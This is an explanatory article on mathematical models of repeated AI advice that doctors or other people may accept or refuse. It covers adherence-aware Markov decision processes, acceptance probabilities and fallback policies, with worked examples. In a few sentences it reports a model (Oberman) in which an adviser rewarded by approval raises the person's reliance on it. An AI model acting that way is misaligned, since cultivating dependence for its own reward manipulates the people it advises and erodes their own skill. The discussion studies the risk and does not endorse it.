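# Formal models of repeated AI advice that a person may accept or refuse

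## What does it mean to treat advice as a sequential decision problem?

An AI adviser recommends actions but cannot take them. It affects the world only through what a person does after receiving a recommendation, and the person may follow it, refuse it or do something else. Researchers in artificial intelligence and operations research model repeated advice as a sequential decision problem, which is a series of choices where each choice has an immediate result and also affects the situation in which the next one is made. Given a description of how the person responds, they can compute which recommendations lead to the best results over the whole series.

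A doctor treating a hospital patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, examines the patient at each review and decides how much intravenous fluid to give, and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) lists sepsis treatment among the cases its model covers. Before the doctor decides, software suggests a dose. The doctor prescribes that dose or a different one, and only the prescribed dose reaches the patient. The patient improves or worsens, and at the next review the software makes a new suggestion. The patient's condition at each review is called the *state*, the suggestion is the *recommendation*, the prescription is the *human action*, and a number that scores the outcome is the *reward*.

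Advice from such software influences some of real doctors' decisions, but not all. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their dose of fluid or vasopressor in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Some of the unchanged doses may already have matched the suggestion.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four items:

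- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A, the set of available actions;
- T(s'|s,a), the transition probabilities: the chance that action a in state s leads to state s';
- R(s,a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t, which is also the weight it would have if the whole process had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward one can expect from there onwards, and the best achievable value V satisfies

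V(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s') ].

In words: take the action with the best sum of reward now and discounted value later.

The discount factor, γ, can matter as much as the rewards. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) describes a choice between bridges. A safe bridge gives a reward of 15 at once and then 10 with probability 0.8. A riskier-looking one gives −15 at once and then 150 with probability 0.99. At γ = 0.2 the safe bridge is worth 16.6 and the other 14.7, so a short-sighted person takes the safe one. At γ = 0.99 the values are 22.9 and 132. A person and an adviser who discount the future differently can therefore disagree about the right action even if they agree on every fact about the bridges.

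The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. This is hard to satisfy for advice. A doctor who followed a bad suggestion last week may be less willing to follow one today, and a state based only on the patient's chart would omit that.

### Hidden states and beliefs

Often the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations and a function O(o|s',a), the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s'. In place of the state, the decision-maker works from a *belief* b, a probability for each state the world might be in. After each action and observation the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

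b'(s') = O(o|s',a) Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s) / Pr(o|a,b).

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state. The factor O gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a belief of one third for each of those three. Its moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise go in the opposite direction. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief for the fourth square rises to 0.736.

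When an AI advises a person, the hidden part of the state is usually something about that person. Suppose a doctor is equally likely to be receptive, accepting 80% of suggestions, or sceptical, accepting 30%. If the doctor accepts one suggestion, the probability that they are receptive rises from 50% to 73%. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) model an adviser that similarly assigns probabilities to the person's possible goals and biases. Other models treat trust as a hidden quantity that rises and falls with experience.

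### Noisy choice

People do not always pick the option they value most, and a model that supposed they did would break down at the first exception. The usual remedy is softmax choice:

P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q(a')),

where Q(a) is the value of option a and β sets how sharply value matters. Take two treatments, one worth 1 and the other 0. With β = 0 the doctor chooses at random, 50% each. With β = 1 the better treatment gets 73% of the choices, with β = 2 it gets 88%, and with β = 5 more than 99%.

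In De Peuter and Kaski's model, a person's choices depend on how valuable the actions seem to them. The person first picks an action by a softmax rule, then uses another softmax rule to decide whether to switch to the recommended one. If the doctor wrongly judges the recommended dose to be worse by 1, then at β = 1 the chance of switching is only 27%, however good the dose really is. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, trace some such misjudgements to memory. Their simulated people choose by softmax using beliefs built from a faulty record of what they have seen, so their behaviour looks irrational from outside. Someone might, for example, look for a phone in the wrong room because they have forgotten where they last used it.

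### The adviser's own problem

The doctor faces a Markov decision process (MDP) whose actions are treatments, while the adviser faces a different MDP whose actions are recommendations. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto count everything that a decision-maker cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By that rule, both the doctor and the patient are part of the adviser's environment.

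Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, write this problem out. The states are those of the original task. The available actions are all the recommendations plus one more, *deferring*, which means giving no recommendation and leaving the person to decide alone. The transitions run through the person:

T'(s'|s,advice) = Σ_a P(a|s,advice) T(s'|s,a).

The probability of moving to state s' after a piece of advice is a sum over the actions the person might take. Each term is the chance that they take the action, given the advice, multiplied by the chance that the action leads to s'. The adviser's expected reward is also an average over these actions, Σ_a P(a|s,advice) R(s,a).

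Suppose a vasopressor would stabilise the patient with probability 0.9 and fluid alone with probability 0.7. The doctor gives fluid by default and accepts a suggestion half the time. Recommending the vasopressor then stabilises the patient with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. No recommendation achieves 0.9, because the adviser can recommend the vasopressor but cannot give it.

Once P is known, the result is an ordinary MDP that standard algorithms can solve. Shekhar and colleagues, who split each round into proposing, evaluating and executing, acknowledge that a single transition table could represent all three steps without mentioning a person. They argue for keeping the evaluation separate so that a modeller who learns something new about how people respond can change P without changing the description of the task.

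The formula also separates two kinds of advice. *Task-optimal advice* would be best if the person always complied. *Acceptance-aware advice* is best given how the person will actually respond, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's adherence-aware MDP is one way to compute it.

### Four modelling choices

To fill in the formula, a modeller has to settle four matters, and most disagreements between published models come down to one of them.

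The *response rule* is P, the probability of each human action given the situation and the advice. The simplest version uses the same acceptance probability on every occasion. Chen and colleagues let it vary with the state and the recommendation. Shekhar and colleagues also make it depend on attention. In their simulated grid, the chance that a person accepts the same recommendation above one of the bridges rises from 0.47 at very low attention to 0.86 at very high attention. The general formula also allows responses other than accepting or refusing, such as a doctor choosing a dose halfway between two others.

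The *fallback policy* is what the person does when they do not follow the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take it to be the current standard of care, which one can estimate from historical decisions. The value of a recommendation depends on the fallback, since advising a doctor to do what they would have done anyway changes nothing. The response rule and the fallback policy together produce the *effective policy*, which is how the person actually behaves. The fallback is harder to estimate once advice begins, because when a doctor complies, the records no longer show what they would have done without the advice.

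A modeller must also decide whether the person's acceptance of advice and their fallback policy, meaning how they act without it, change over time. Chen and colleagues hold both fixed. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) defines acceptance as a function of the whole history, though its main method assumes that acceptance does not change over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) makes the share of behaviour that follows the advice part of the state, and the adviser's messages raise that share. It keeps the fallback policy constant, which Oberman lists as a limitation because unassisted skill in reality decays with disuse.

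The last choice is whose reward the adviser maximises. In Chen and colleagues' model, the adviser maximises the reward from the person's own task. De Peuter and Kaski's adviser does too, but has to infer that reward. In Oberman's main case, the adviser's reward comes from the person's approval in each round, which may not match their interests.

The result of such a calculation can depend on an easily missed choice of whose payoffs to use and over what horizon. Shekhar and colleagues calculate that advising a person to take the riskier-looking bridge is better than letting the robot choose for itself only if the person accepts at least 90% of the time. They value the robot's choice by the robot's payoffs, accepted advice by the person's payoffs with a long horizon, and refused advice by the person's payoffs with a short one. They present this scheme as illustrative. Scoring all three outcomes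 by the person's payoffs with the long horizon lowers the threshold to about 57%.

### From one round to many

Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time and a person deciding alone is right 60% of the time. If the person accepts half of the recommendations, regardless of who is right, the pair is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% of the time.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that drops the strong assumption that people accept advice at the same rate regardless of who is right. If the person and the adviser in the example make independent errors, both are right in 54% of cases, only the adviser in 36%, and only the person in 6%. Across ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer 34% of the time, and they rejected incorrect opposing advice 80% of the time. At those rates,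 the person in the example would end up right about 71% of the time. People showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, but in this example they would still do worse than someone who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, because they refused too often.

When advice is poor, people can do better by refusing some of it than by always complying. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on cases chosen to be complex in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always complied.

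If acceptance is independent of quality, the pair's accuracy in a single round lies between the person's and the adviser's, so advice from a more accurate adviser cannot make the person less accurate. This guarantee does not hold over many rounds. A course of treatment may work only if the doctor carries out several consecutive steps, and a doctor who accepts each recommendation with 50% probability has a 3% chance of accepting five in a row. Otherwise, the doctor falls back on their own habits partway through the adviser's plan. Dieckow and Murena construct a two-step task in which a person who follows task-optimal advice a quarter of the time does worse than with no advice.

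Small effects also add up. When γ = 0.9 and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. If advice shifts the probabilities of what happens at each step by at most one percentage point, a bound that Oberman uses allows that total to shift by as much as 1. In most tasks the shift in reward will be much smaller, but a one-point shift in probabilities would be hard to detect by checking any single round.

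The person's response determines what happens to the patient and is also evidence about what they will accept next time. The experience may also change what they will accept. An adviser that plans ahead takes both into account, so the length of the relationship can change the best recommendation even when the task is identical in every round. In Oberman's worked example, the best policy for an adviser whose reward is approval builds up the person's reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen.

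## Why can the best decision be the wrong recommendation?

In a two-step task that Dieckow and Murena presented at a 2026 conference on autonomous agents, a person starts at a fork. Going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second fork, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice, for a total reward of 1.

The person in the example is inexperienced. Without advice, they go left at the first fork and collect 0.5. If they reached the second fork, they would choose at random and earn 0 on average.

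Suppose the adviser gives task-optimal advice, which is to go right at both forks, and the person accepts each recommendation with probability α. At the second fork, the person accepts with probability α and earns 1, or refuses and earns 0 on average, so reaching that fork is worth α. At the first fork, the person refuses with probability 1 − α and collects 0.5, or accepts with probability α and moves on to something worth α. The expected total is

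(1 − α)/2 + α².

This differs from the unadvised 0.5 by α(α − ½), which is the chance that the person accepts the first recommendation multiplied by what they gain or lose by accepting it. The difference is positive only if α is greater than ½. The expected total is lowest at α = ¼, where it is 0.4375. At that level, three people in four ignore the first recommendation and keep their 0.5. All of the harm falls on the fourth, who accepts it and goes right, then has only a 62.5% chance of choosing correctly at the second fork and earns 0.25 on average.

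When α is below ½, the adviser should recommend left at the first fork. The person then goes left whether they accept or refuse, and earns 0.5, the same as they would without advice. If the person did reach the second fork, the adviser should still recommend right.

Advice can also do harm in a single decision. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time alone and a decision aid that is right 70% of the time. Considering and rejecting the aid's advice takes time, so the person's accuracy after a rejection falls to 40%. If they accept half of the advice, they are right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. They would have to accept two thirds of it to get back to 60%. Changing the recommendations would not fix this, because the harm comes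 from the time taken to consider and reject advice. In the two-step task, refusing does no harm in itself, and a different recommendation removes the harm completely.

### The adherence-aware MDP

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet released a general model of this problem as a preprint in 2022 and published it in the journal *Management Science* in January 2026. They write θ for the acceptance probability, π_alg for the adviser's recommendations and π_base for the fallback policy. The effective policy is a mixture:

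π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base.

Here θ is the same in every state. The adviser chooses π_alg so that π_eff earns as much discounted reward as possible. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call this an adherence-aware MDP. The value of the best advice satisfies

v(s) = θ max_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s') ] + (1 − θ) Σ_b π_base(b|s) [ R(s,b) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,b) v(s') ].

The adviser's choice affects only the part multiplied by θ. The rest describes what happens after a refusal, which is the same whichever action the adviser recommends. The adviser therefore compares actions as in any MDP. Refusal affects this comparison through v, the value of a future in which the person will keep refusing some of the advice. At the first fork of the two-step task, an adviser who ignores refusal compares 0.5 with 1, while one who allows for it compares 0.5 with α.

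When θ = 1, v is the value of a future in which the person follows every later recommendation. As θ approaches 0, v approaches the value of the person's unadvised behaviour. The best advice for someone who hardly ever accepts it is therefore the best single departure from their usual behaviour, assuming they return to that behaviour immediately afterwards.

As before, the adviser's problem is itself an ordinary MDP whose actions are recommendations. Under this response rule, its altered rewards and transitions are

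R'(s,a) = θ R(s,a) + (1 − θ) Σ_b π_base(b|s) R(s,b),

T'(s'|s,a) = θ T(s'|s,a) + (1 − θ) Σ_b π_base(b|s) T(s'|s,b).

At the second fork, recommending right has a new reward of α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α, and recommending left has a new reward of −α. A standard way to solve this MDP is to start with v = 0 everywhere and apply the equation for v repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The adviser doesn't need to randomise its recommendations or remember earlier rounds, even though the person's behaviour will look random.

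The altered problem is called a *surrogate MDP*, a term from research on a different subject. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, studied programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but sometimes takes a random one to look for something better. Suppose it has to walk to a goal beside a cliff. The shortest route runs along the edge, where a random step will eventually make it fall. A program that plans for its own random steps keeps some distance from the edge.

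In the advice problem, the fallback policy replaces the random steps. The mathematics is the same, but the designer of a learning program can reduce its exploration, while an adviser has to take the person's refusals as given.

Shani and colleagues prove a bound that gives some idea of when refusals matter. Let L be the most that a person can lose by taking one fallback action and then acting perfectly from then on. The value of the best advice falls short of the value of full compliance by at most (1 − θ)L/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.9, L = 0.2 and the person refuses half the time (θ = 0.5), the shortfall is at most 1. L is small in most everyday tasks, because mistakes can be put right, but it is large near a cliff.

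### What ignoring refusal can cost

The reward an adviser can lose by ignoring refusal has no upper limit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove this with a five-state task that can be read as a choice of treatment.

A doctor can start a patient on an established treatment or on a new one that gives a one-off benefit of 0.1. Both treatments need a follow-up decision. The right follow-up puts the patient in permanent good health, with a reward of 1 in every period, and the wrong one leaves them permanently in a state with a reward of 0. Without advice, the doctor uses the established treatment and follows it up correctly. They have never used the new treatment and would get its follow-up wrong.

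If the doctor always complied, the adviser should recommend the new treatment and then the right follow-up. At γ = 0.99, the doctor alone achieves a total of about 98.0, and full compliance would raise that to 98.1. But if the doctor accepts only half of the recommendations, half of the patients receive the new treatment, and half of those get the wrong follow-up. A quarter of all patients then end up in the bad state, and the average total drops to about 73.6, more than 24 points below what the doctor achieves alone. Recommending the new treatment is worthwhile only if the doctor accepts at least 99.9% of the time.

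If the acceptance probability θ is strictly between 0 and 1, a share θ(1 − θ) of patients ends up in the bad state. As γ approaches 1, the future counts for more, so good health is worth more and the loss grows without bound. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculate a loss about twice as large, because their adviser also recommends the wrong follow-up to the established treatment. That policy still counts as task-optimal, since a doctor who always complied would never face the follow-up decision. The theorem also holds when the adviser recommends the right follow-up.

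"Arbitrarily much" refers to the absolute amount of reward. In the treatment example, if the follow-up advice is sensible, the loss is at most a quarter of the reward the doctor achieves alone. The proof constructs a suitable task for each value of θ, so it shows that the harm is possible but not how common it is.

In both the treatment example and the two-step task, the person's fallback policy is tolerable in the situations they normally get into but bad in those they normally avoid. Task-optimal advice leads them into an unfamiliar situation, on the assumption that further advice will get them out.

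### How the best advice depends on acceptance

If the adviser adjusts its advice to θ, a more compliant person never does worse. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove this with a short argument. Suppose one doctor accepts 40% of recommendations and another accepts 80%. The adviser can toss a coin before each recommendation to the second doctor. On heads, it gives the advice it would have given the first doctor, and on tails, it recommends the fallback action. The second doctor then deviates from the fallback policy as often as the first, and both get the same results. The best advice for the second doctor is at least as good as this.

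At θ = 0 the person follows the fallback policy, so the best advice is never worse than no advice. Dieckow and Murena state the same guarantee for acceptance probabilities that vary by state and recommendation. The guarantee depends on the adviser having the right model of the task, the fallback policy and the acceptance probability.

When the advice stays fixed, greater compliance can make results worse. In the two-step task with task-optimal advice, raising α from 0 to ¼ lowers the expected total from 0.5 to 0.4375. Similarly, if the designers of a hospital's software assumed full compliance, a campaign to make doctors follow it more often could worsen results at first.

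Shani and colleagues prove a result that limits this danger. Applied to advice, it means that recommendations that are optimal for one acceptance probability do at least as well with anyone who accepts more often. If the software's recommendations were optimal for doctors who accept 40% of them, raising that to 60% could not make results worse, even without a software update.

The best advice changes in jumps as θ varies. There are finitely many ways to assign one recommendation to each state, and the value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in θ. Two such curves either coincide or cross finitely many times, so the range from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many intervals, each with one best set of recommendations. The interval ending at θ = 1 always has some width, so task-optimal advice is best for people who accept often enough. The threshold is 50% in the two-step task and 99.9% in the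 treatment example at γ = 0.99. An adviser needs a precise estimate of θ only near the boundary between two intervals.

If repeating the fallback policy is the best advice at some θ, it is also the best at every lower θ. But a low θ does not always make it the best advice. Suppose a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, and the treatment of one has no effect on who comes next. The discounted value of the future is then the same whatever the doctor does now, so the adviser should recommend the action with the highest immediate reward, even to a doctor who accepts one recommendation in a hundred. Refusals make the advice less valuable but do not change which action the adviser should recommend. The best decision and the best recommendation can differ only when a decision affects the situations the person will face later.

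A similar exception applies within a longer task. If following the fallback policy from some state already achieves the best value possible under full compliance, the adviser can recommend the fallback action in that state, whatever θ is.

### If the adviser does not know the acceptance probability

The model treats θ as known, but in practice an adviser might know only that it lies in some range. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider an adviser who wants the best worst-case result over that range. The solution is to plan as if θ had its lowest possible value. The adviser therefore needs only a lower bound, which is easier to obtain than an exact estimate. A related method handles uncertainty about the fallback policy, provided that what the person might do in one state doesn't restrict what they might do in another.

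This caution can lead to a much lower reward. Suppose an adviser in the two-step task knows only that α is between 0.4 and 0.9. If it plans for 0.4, it recommends left, which earns 0.5. If α is actually 0.9, recommending right twice would have earned 0.86.

Dieckow and Murena tested wrong estimates in a simulation where a user crosses a grid to reach a target worth 1, loses 0.01 for each step, and is attracted to some landmarks and repelled by others. Performance suffered most when the adviser greatly overestimated the user's willingness to accept. This pattern doesn't hold in the two-step task, where assuming full compliance when α is ¼ loses 0.0625, but assuming ¼ when the person always complies loses 0.5. In general, an adviser who is right about everything else can leave the person worse off than they would have been alone by overestimating acceptance, but not by underestimating it.

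In the same grid, Dieckow and Murena compared the two kinds of advice for 20 randomly generated sets of likes and dislikes, using an adviser that had the user's parameters. Acceptance-aware advice earned more on average than task-optimal advice and gave more consistent results, especially when the user rarely accepted advice. They also developed a method to estimate these parameters during the interaction.

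### Which kinds of refusal lead to the same advice?

The basic model treats each refusal as the toss of a biased coin, but people refuse for reasons, such as distrust or information that the software lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet examine how far the model's assumptions about refusal can change without changing the best advice.

The best advice is the same whether the person's willingness to accept is fixed at θ or varies at random around an average of θ, as long as its values at different times are independent. At any one time, it may be correlated across states. For example, a tired doctor might be less receptive on a given day whatever condition the patient is in. The probability of any sequence of events is a product with one factor for each time step. When the factors are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so only θ matters.

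The conclusion can reverse if a person's decisions to accept advice are not independent over time. Suppose two groups face the two-step task, and in each group a quarter of people accept the recommendation at the first fork. In the first group, everyone accepts each recommendation independently with probability ¼. Advising them to go right twice gives an average payoff of 0.4375, so the adviser should recommend left. In the second group, a quarter of people accept every recommendation and the rest accept none. The same advice gives an average payoff of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the adviser should recommend right. The adviser cannot tell which group it is dealing with from the acceptance rate at the first fork.

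If a person accepts either all of the advice or none of it, task-optimal advice is always best. This is because the average result is θ times the value of full compliance plus 1 − θ times the value of the fallback policy, and the adviser can influence only the value of full compliance.

Nobody has shown whether planning for the average θ gives the best advice when people are consistent in other ways. A doctor might decide once, for each type of patient, how far to trust the software, and never reconsider. Or each doctor might have a constant acceptance probability, such as 0.2 for one and 0.7 for another. In both cases the same random quantity appears at several time steps, so the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. This gap is significant because lasting differences between people are at least as plausible as an independent random choice at every recommendation.

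Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider an adversary who sets the person's acceptance probability anywhere between θ and 1 to make the result as bad as possible. In four versions of the model, the adversary can vary this probability with the state, with time, with both or with neither. The best advice and its value are the same as in the basic model in all four. When the advice is optimal, accepting it is never worse than falling back, so the adversary does the most harm by keeping acceptance at θ throughout, which every version allows.

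The equivalence holds only for the best advice. Suppose the adversary in the two-step task can choose any acceptance probability from ¼ upwards, separately at each fork, and the adviser recommends going right at both forks. The adversary minimises the expected total by making the person always accept at the first fork and refuse as often as possible at the second. The expected total is then 0.25, compared with 0.4375 when the person accepts a quarter of the time at both forks. Recommending left guarantees 0.5 in either case.

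A person may be willing to change their habits in only a few situations, which makes the problem much harder. Suppose they follow the advice in at most k states and use the fallback policy in all the others, and the adviser wants to know the worst result this could produce. Without this limit, the adviser can work out the answer one state at a time. The limit means that accepting advice in one state leaves fewer acceptances for the others. Accepting also changes how often the person reaches the other states, so the effect of each acceptance depends on all the rest. With 50 states and a limit of 10, there are about ten billion ways to choose 10 states in which the person follows the advice.

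Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that no efficient algorithm can approximate the answer to within a certain constant factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof links the problem to a shop's choice of which k products to display when customers who cannot find one product may switch to another. Even evaluating fixed advice is this hard. One can still write the problem in a form that standard optimisation software accepts, but the software is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

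### How large is the loss in less extreme tasks?

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet measured how much ignoring refusal reduces performance in two simulated tasks, both with a discount factor of 0.99. In each, they compared task-optimal advice with the best advice for the person's actual θ.

In one task, an operator maintains a machine that passes through eight conditions, the last of which is broken. In each period the operator either repairs the machine or waits. A working machine earns 20 per period, a normal repair period earns 18, a long repair period earns 10, and a broken machine earns nothing. The task-optimal policy is to wait in the four best conditions and repair in the rest.

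The other is a simplified medical task. A patient is in one of five states of health or has died, and a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug. While the patient is alive, these doses earn rewards of 20, 15 and 10 per period, because lighter treatment is less invasive. The task-optimal policy is to give a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three.

| Task | Fallback policy | Largest loss from task-optimal advice | Task-optimal advice is best when θ is at least |
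|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Always wait | 13.34% | 0.88 |
| Medical | Always low dose | 6.52% | 0.82 |
| Medical | Always medium dose | 0.97% | 0.51 |
| Medical | Always high dose | close to 0% | 0.20 |

The three medical rows describe the same disease, the same drug and the same task-optimal advice. Only the doctor's habits differ, and they determine whether the adviser can ignore refusals without much loss. A plausible reason is that a doctor who always gives a high dose gives up some reward in each period but keeps the patient out of danger, so a refusal does little lasting harm, whereas if a doctor gives a very sick patient a low dose, the patient may die.

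The machine task follows the same pattern. An operator who never repairs anything unprompted can leave a machine broken for many periods. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's simulations with this operator, the loss changed steeply for θ between 0 and 0.2, so a small error in estimating a very low acceptance probability could add substantially to the loss. When they simulated an operator who does repair a broken machine, the loss was at most about 0.5% for θ of 0.35 or more and reached 4.01% for lower θ.

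These losses are far smaller than the theorem allows, though a 13% loss would matter to any business. They come from two stylised tasks with simulated people whose acceptance probability is constant and known to the adviser, so they are evidence of how sensitive such tasks are to refusal rather than estimates of what real advisory software loses.

### When refusal improves on both policies

Refusal can also help if the adviser is wrong about something. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet change one number in their five-state example, so that the state that was worth nothing now earns 2 per period, twice as much as the other final state. In terms of treatments, the doctor never starts the new treatment but would choose the best follow-up to it. The adviser recommends the new treatment and then an inferior follow-up. For the established treatment, the adviser knows the better follow-up and the doctor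 does not.

At γ = 0.5, the doctor alone achieves 0.5 and full compliance achieves 0.55. A doctor who accepts half of the recommendations achieves 0.775. Some patients start the new treatment because the doctor accepted one recommendation, and then get the better follow-up because the doctor refused the next. Partial acceptance does better than both the doctor alone and full compliance at every θ between 0.05 and 1.

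This cannot happen if either policy is optimal for the task, since no mixture can beat an optimal policy. The example therefore gives no reason to welcome refusals of good advice. An adviser that knew the true rewards would recommend the better follow-up to whichever treatment the patient had received, and would achieve 0.9 with the same half-compliant doctor.

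## How can the chance that a recommendation is accepted be represented?

If a model gives a doctor a constant acceptance probability, the doctor is as likely to follow advice to stop a treatment as advice to adjust a dose slightly, which is true of few real doctors. Richer response rules can let the probability vary with the advice, but each adds quantities to estimate.

### One number or many

The simplest response rule is the mixture behind the adherence-aware MDP, π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base, whose only parameter, θ, is the chance that the person follows the recommendation. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time. This means θ was at most 0.29, and it could have been lower because some merchants who left a recommendation unchanged may have wanted the same thing anyway. A single θ suits an adviser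 that doesn't know why people refuse, but it can't represent a tendency to refuse some recommendations more than others.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest two ways the chance of acceptance may vary. Doctors may overrule software more often when a patient is in a critical condition. A separate acceptance probability θ for each state can represent this, and the same solution methods still work. Doctors may also be more willing to accept a dose close to the one they had in mind. To represent this, θ must also depend on the recommendation.

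When θ differs between doses, the mixture formula can give probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose a doctor would always give a low dose without advice, the adviser always recommends a high one, and θ is 0.3 for the high dose and 0.9 for the low one. Applying the formula to each dose with its own θ gives the high dose a probability of 0.3 and the low dose a probability of 0.1, for a total of 0.4. Using only the θ of the recommended dose fixes this. The doctor then gives the high dose with probability 0.3 and the low dose with probability 0.7.

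Chen and colleagues write the probability that a person adopts recommendation a in state s as θ(s,a). This probability can change which recommendation is best, even for a single decision. Suppose the best treatment is worth 10 but the doctor accepts it only 20% of the time, a second treatment is worth 8 and is accepted 90% of the time, and the doctor's usual treatment, used after a refusal, is worth 5. Recommending the best treatment yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 on average, while recommending the second yields 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7. If θ were the same for both, the adviser should always recommend the treatment worth 10. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning* establishes general conditions under which it is worthwhile to recommend a less valuable option that is more likely to be accepted.

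The drawback of θ(s,a) is that it can require many acceptance probabilities, such as 500 for fifty patient conditions and ten doses. Unless the modeller links these probabilities, a doctor's refusal of one dose for one condition provides no information about the other 499.

*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) uses a more compact rule for an app that recommends treatments to patients. The chance that a patient accepts treatment i at time t is σ(x_t + μ_i), where x_t is the patient's current engagement, μ_i is a fixed shift for that treatment, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose μ is −1 for a demanding exercise and 0.5 for a short reading. At an engagement of 0, the patient accepts the exercise 27% of the time and the reading 62% of the time. At an engagement of 1, the acceptance rates are 50% and 82%. Ten treatments need only ten shifts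 and one engagement level, and a response to any treatment helps estimate that level. But the modeller has to assume that the treatments keep the same order of popularity at every level of engagement.

### What does the person do after refusing?

Two papers can use the same acceptance probability and mean different things by it, because they make different assumptions about what a refusal is.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that a person who refuses a recommendation follows their fallback policy. Dieckow and Murena assume the same, as does *When not to help* (2025), where a person who ignores the AI decides independently. The fallback policy may happen to select the recommended action, so a person can take that action without having accepted the advice.

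In the response rule of Chen and colleagues, refusing means taking any action except the recommended one. The person takes the recommended action r with probability θ(s,r), and any other action a with probability

(1 − θ(s,r)) × π_base(a|s) / (1 − π_base(r|s)).

The division rescales the person's usual probabilities so that they add up to one after r has been removed.

Suppose a doctor gives a high dose half the time without advice and 80% of the time when the adviser recommends it. If refusal means returning to the fallback policy, then the chance of acceptance, θ, satisfies θ + (1 − θ) × 0.5 = 0.8, so θ is 0.6. If refusal means not giving the high dose, θ is 0.8.

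In general, if the person would take the action with probability p without advice and q with it, θ is (q − p)/(1 − p) under the fallback meaning and q under the other. After this conversion, the two rules give every action the same probability. Using a number from one paper in the other's formula without converting it can give a wrong prediction. For example, a modeller who puts 0.8 into the fallback formula would predict that the doctor gives the high dose 90% of the time.

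The rules differ in substance only when q is below p, meaning that recommending an action makes the person less likely to take it. Chen and colleagues' formula allows this, but the fallback formula does not for any θ between 0 and 1. Suppose a person chooses between a good and a bad action at random, and θ for the bad action is 0. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, recommending the bad action guarantees that the person takes the good one. Raising θ for the bad action to 0.5 would remove this guarantee and could lower the best reward the adviser can achieve. Chen and colleagues state that a higher acceptance probability never lowers the best achievable reward, but this requires the extra condition that recommending an action never makes the person less likely to take it.

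A third possibility is that people who refuse do the opposite of what the adviser recommended. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulate a robot that scans buildings for threats and recommends whether a human partner should wear protective gear before entering. They compare a "disuse" model, in which a person who refuses decides alone, with a "reverse psychology" model, in which that person does the opposite. In both models, the chance of acceptance rises with trust.

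The table shows what each meaning predicts for a doctor whose adviser recommends a high dose. The last row treats a low dose as the opposite of a high one.

| Rule | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Return to fallback policy, θ = 0.6 | 8% | 12% | 80% |
| Anything but the advised action, θ = 0.6 | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| Anything but the advised action, θ = 0.8 | 8% | 12% | 80% |
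| Do the opposite, θ = 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

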